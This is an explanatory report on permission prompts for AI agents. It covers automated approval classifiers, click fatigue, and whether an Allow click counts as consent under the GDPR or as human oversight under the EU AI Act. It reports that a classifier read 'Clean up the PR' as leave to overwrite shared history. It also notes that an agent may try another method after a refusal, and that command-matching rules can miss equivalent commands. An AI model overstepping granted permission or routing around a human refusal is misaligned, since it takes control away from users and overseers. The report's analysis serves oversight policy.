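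The best argument against automated review is that the model often has to infer what the user wants. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A carefully worded prompt would help more here than a better guess, because the user could answer it in a second.

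The problem is worse when the settings make it seem that the user is still in charge. Someone who deliberately turns on auto mode knows that a model will answer for them, but someone who chooses "Needs approval" has good reason to expect a prompt and may therefore stop checking the agent's work. Michael and Roesner warn that this creates the appearance of control while reducing actual control. Making auto mode the default raises a similar concern, because a user may see the one-time notice and never think about the setting again.

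This objection is stronger against hidden review than against automated review in general. An agent could report each risky action it had approved, along with the words it took as permission. Users could then see when the reviewer had read their request too broadly, though often only after the action was taken.

For actions that need review before they run, Claude Code lets users write an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode. A programmer can require a prompt before every upload to a shared project and leave other actions to the classifier. But these rules match the wording of a command, so they can miss a different command that does the same thing. They also protect only users who write them, and those who accept the default without reading about it probably won't.

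## Whether an approval click counts as consent or human oversight in law

In EU law, a click on Allow could count as consent to the use of personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or as human oversight of an AI system under the AI Act. Neither law's test mentions permission prompts, so applying either test to an agent takes some interpretation.

### When a company needs consent

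Consent under the GDPR concerns the use of personal data. When a person approves a £240 payment, the click can be GDPR consent only to what a company does with personal data while handling the payment, such as reading the invoice. Payment law determines whether the bank may treat the payment as authorised.

Even then, the company may not need consent. *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, lists consent as one of six legal grounds for using personal data. If a company needs the data to perform a contract with the person, such as an address for a delivery, consent is the wrong ground. An agent's maker could argue that it must read the invoice to provide the service the user asked for. The prompt would still be a useful safeguard, but the company's legal ground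 wouldn't depend on it. The EDPB strictly interprets what is "necessary" for a contract, so this argument would be weaker for the rest of the mailbox.

The GDPR also defines consent as a person's agreement to the use of data about themselves. A mailbox contains other people's data, and its owner can't consent for them by clicking Allow.

### The four conditions of consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

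Consent must be **freely given**, which means people must be able to refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need, and works less well once the user withdraws permission, so the consent was never valid. An agent that can't pay a bill because the user refused it access to the bank is different, because it needed that access to make the payment.

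A company must also let people consent to each purpose separately. A single Allow button that covered both paying an invoice and using it for marketing would not meet this requirement. The EDPB considers employees' consent unlikely to be freely given because they may fear the consequences of refusing, so an employer can rarely rely on an employee's click.

Consent must be **specific**, but an "Always Allow" grant isn't invalid merely because it lasts. The EDPB accepts that asking once can be enough in principle, but the company needs new consent if its purpose changes. If the stated purpose is paying an invoice, the consent doesn't cover summarising newsletters a week later. A purpose such as "carrying out your requests" would cover both, but it may be too vague. The EDPB's guidelines quote earlier advice that "improving users' experience" usually isn't specific enough. An agent's maker could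 reply that the user supplies the missing detail with each request.

To give informed consent, a person needs to know at least who will use what data and why, and that they can withdraw consent. The explanation must be plain enough for an average person to understand. An "Allow search?" prompt with no other explanation would fall well short.

A company can put some of the information on a second screen, but if its identity or purpose appears only there, it will struggle to prove that consent was informed unless it can show that the person opened that screen. The EDPB also describes a company that shows draft requests to panels of customers and keeps testing until the customers understand them. Android's old permission labels would probably have failed such a test, given how people answered Felt and colleagues' quiz.

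Consent must be **unambiguous**, which means the person must take a deliberate action. A click is enough, and so is a swipe if the person knows what it means, but silence and pre-ticked boxes aren't. Permission prompts meet this condition more easily than some of their replacements. When Android gives agents "always allow" access by default, or software predicts the user's answer, the user has taken no action to agree to that use of data. A company that relied on either would need another legal ground.

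Some data, including health data, may require the stricter standard of explicit consent. The EDPB suggests that a company could ask for an emailed "I agree" and then have the person confirm it with a link or code. A screen with "Yes" and "No" boxes can also be enough if its text clearly expresses consent. Clicking a general "Allow" for a mailbox that contains medical letters probably wouldn't count as explicit consent.

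People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. A company that relied on consent for access to a folder would find it hard to defend an app like Claude Cowork, where Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that access inside the app.

### What the EDPB wrote about click fatigue

The guidelines call permission fatigue "click fatigue". The EDPB observes that people face many consent requests every day, and that when they see too many, the requests lose some of their warning effect and people stop reading them. It considers this a particular risk because companies usually ask for consent to do things that would otherwise be unlawful.

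The EDPB makes companies responsible for finding ways to tackle the problem of people consenting without reading, but it doesn't state that such consent is invalid. The law firm Baker McKenzie infers in *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* that it may not be valid, which is a reasonable inference because the GDPR requires consent to be "informed".

The EDPB also accepts that a consent request may have to interrupt the user to some extent to be effective, though it shouldn't disrupt the service unnecessarily. One remedy its guidelines mention is letting people consent through their browser settings, provided that the settings separate the purposes and name the companies involved. This is close to a standing rule, but more detailed than the broad categories in Yan's experiment.

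### Proposals to ask less often

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed something similar in its Digital Omnibus package. People would accept or refuse with a single click that websites could read automatically, and a company would have to wait six months before asking the same question again (Euronews, 2026). Critics objected that the system could create new gatekeepers and make online advertising more expensive for European businesses.

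The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council removed the browser-based system but added cases in which a website needs no consent, such as measuring its audience or keeping a device secure.

The Council would also shorten the time a company must wait before asking again to four months. Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit* reports that this wait applies after a refusal, while *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article on the German site Netzpolitik, reports that it applies after either answer. Germany, which thought three months was enough, voted against the Council's position, as did Austria and Estonia. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two institutions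 must then negotiate.

The proposals are mainly about cookies, and a waiting period would do little for an agent's users. It stops a website from repeating a question someone has already answered, but an agent asks many different questions, and the user approves most of them. A person who approved one payment in October still needs a chance to refuse a different one in November.

### What Article 14 requires

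Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight and applies only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recognising emotions or screening job applicants, and some systems that are regulated products or safety components of such products. An agent that pays a household's bills wouldn't normally be high-risk.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The regulation also lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that bodies may apply to assess, but that listing doesn't make every agent high-risk.

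The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended text, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table compares the abilities an overseer must have with what a permission prompt provides.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What a permission prompt provides |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Little. It shows one proposed action, not how often the agent gets such actions wrong |
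| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | Nothing by itself. A long run of harmless prompts may strengthen the tendency |
| Interpret the system's output correctly | A good deal if it shows the payee and amount, but very little if it shows an obscure command |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to reject the action beforehand, but no way to reverse an approved payment |
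| Interrupt the system or stop it safely | Not necessarily anything, since the agent may try another method after a refusal |

An approval prompt alone covers only part of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Adding a live view, a readable log and a stop button would cover more. The required measures depend on the system's risk, autonomy and context, so a simple system may need fewer.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have checked it separately. For other high-risk systems, people might be able to oversee an agent by watching it work and stopping it when necessary.

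Walter, an expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns against treating human oversight as a "panacea". Walter thinks people wrongly assume they needn't worry about an AI system once a human oversees it, because humans don't always judge its decisions well.

### Who the overseer is

The AI Act also requires the "deployer" of a high-risk system to assign oversight to suitable people. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system and has authority over it, but excludes anyone who does so for personal, non-professional purposes. A consumer who clicks Allow to pay their own electricity bill is therefore neither a deployer nor an overseer assigned by one. The company that built the system still has its own duties.

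The same click can have a different status at work. A company that uses a high-risk agent to screen job applications is the deployer, and the employee who approves the agent's decisions may be the person it has assigned to oversee them. A freelancer who uses an agent to screen applicants for an assistant's job would probably be a deployer too. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists the exclusion for personal use among the boundaries that need close attention. An agent with access to both private and business email could cross that boundary several times a day.

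Providers and deployers already have to support the development of AI literacy among staff who work with AI on their behalf, even if the system isn't high-risk. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The duty presumably covers an employee who approves an agent's actions, but a consumer at home has no employer to provide the training.

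### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading of the law, a clear and rare prompt can count as both consent and human oversight. For consent, the GDPR requires a real choice, adequate information and a deliberate action, and a well-designed prompt can provide all three. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system to enable oversight, and no overseer catches everything. Yan's participants blocked about 60 per cent of overreach when they approved each action from a plain description, which suggests that people can use such prompts. But nobody knows how rare a prompt must be to keep people's attention, and the students in the app store experiment became less careful even with fewer than five prompts a day.

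On the other reading, a prompt can't meet the tests if its designer can predict that people won't read it. Someone who clicks Allow to clear the screen has performed the action without using the information. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which would be hard to claim if reviewers refused only 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did.

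That figure is less useful for judging consent, because the testers had to recognise dangerous commands, not understand how a company would use their data. A low average also doesn't show that a particular person failed to read a particular prompt. Neither the GDPR's definition of consent nor Article 14 of the AI Act sets a minimum share of people who must read or refuse prompts.

The readings are compatible as long as they concern different prompts, but they conflict when each prompt is clear and there are so many that people stop reading. Each prompt might pass on its own. The EDPB's remarks on click fatigue suggest that the number of prompts matters too, but they don't specify when consent stops being valid.

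If consent is disputed, the company has to prove it was valid. The EDPB suggests keeping a record of when and how the person consented and what information they received. For an agent, that would mean storing the wording of the prompt along with the click. Such a record can show that the person had the information but not that they read it, and 60 approvals in one minute would be evidence that they didn't read it.
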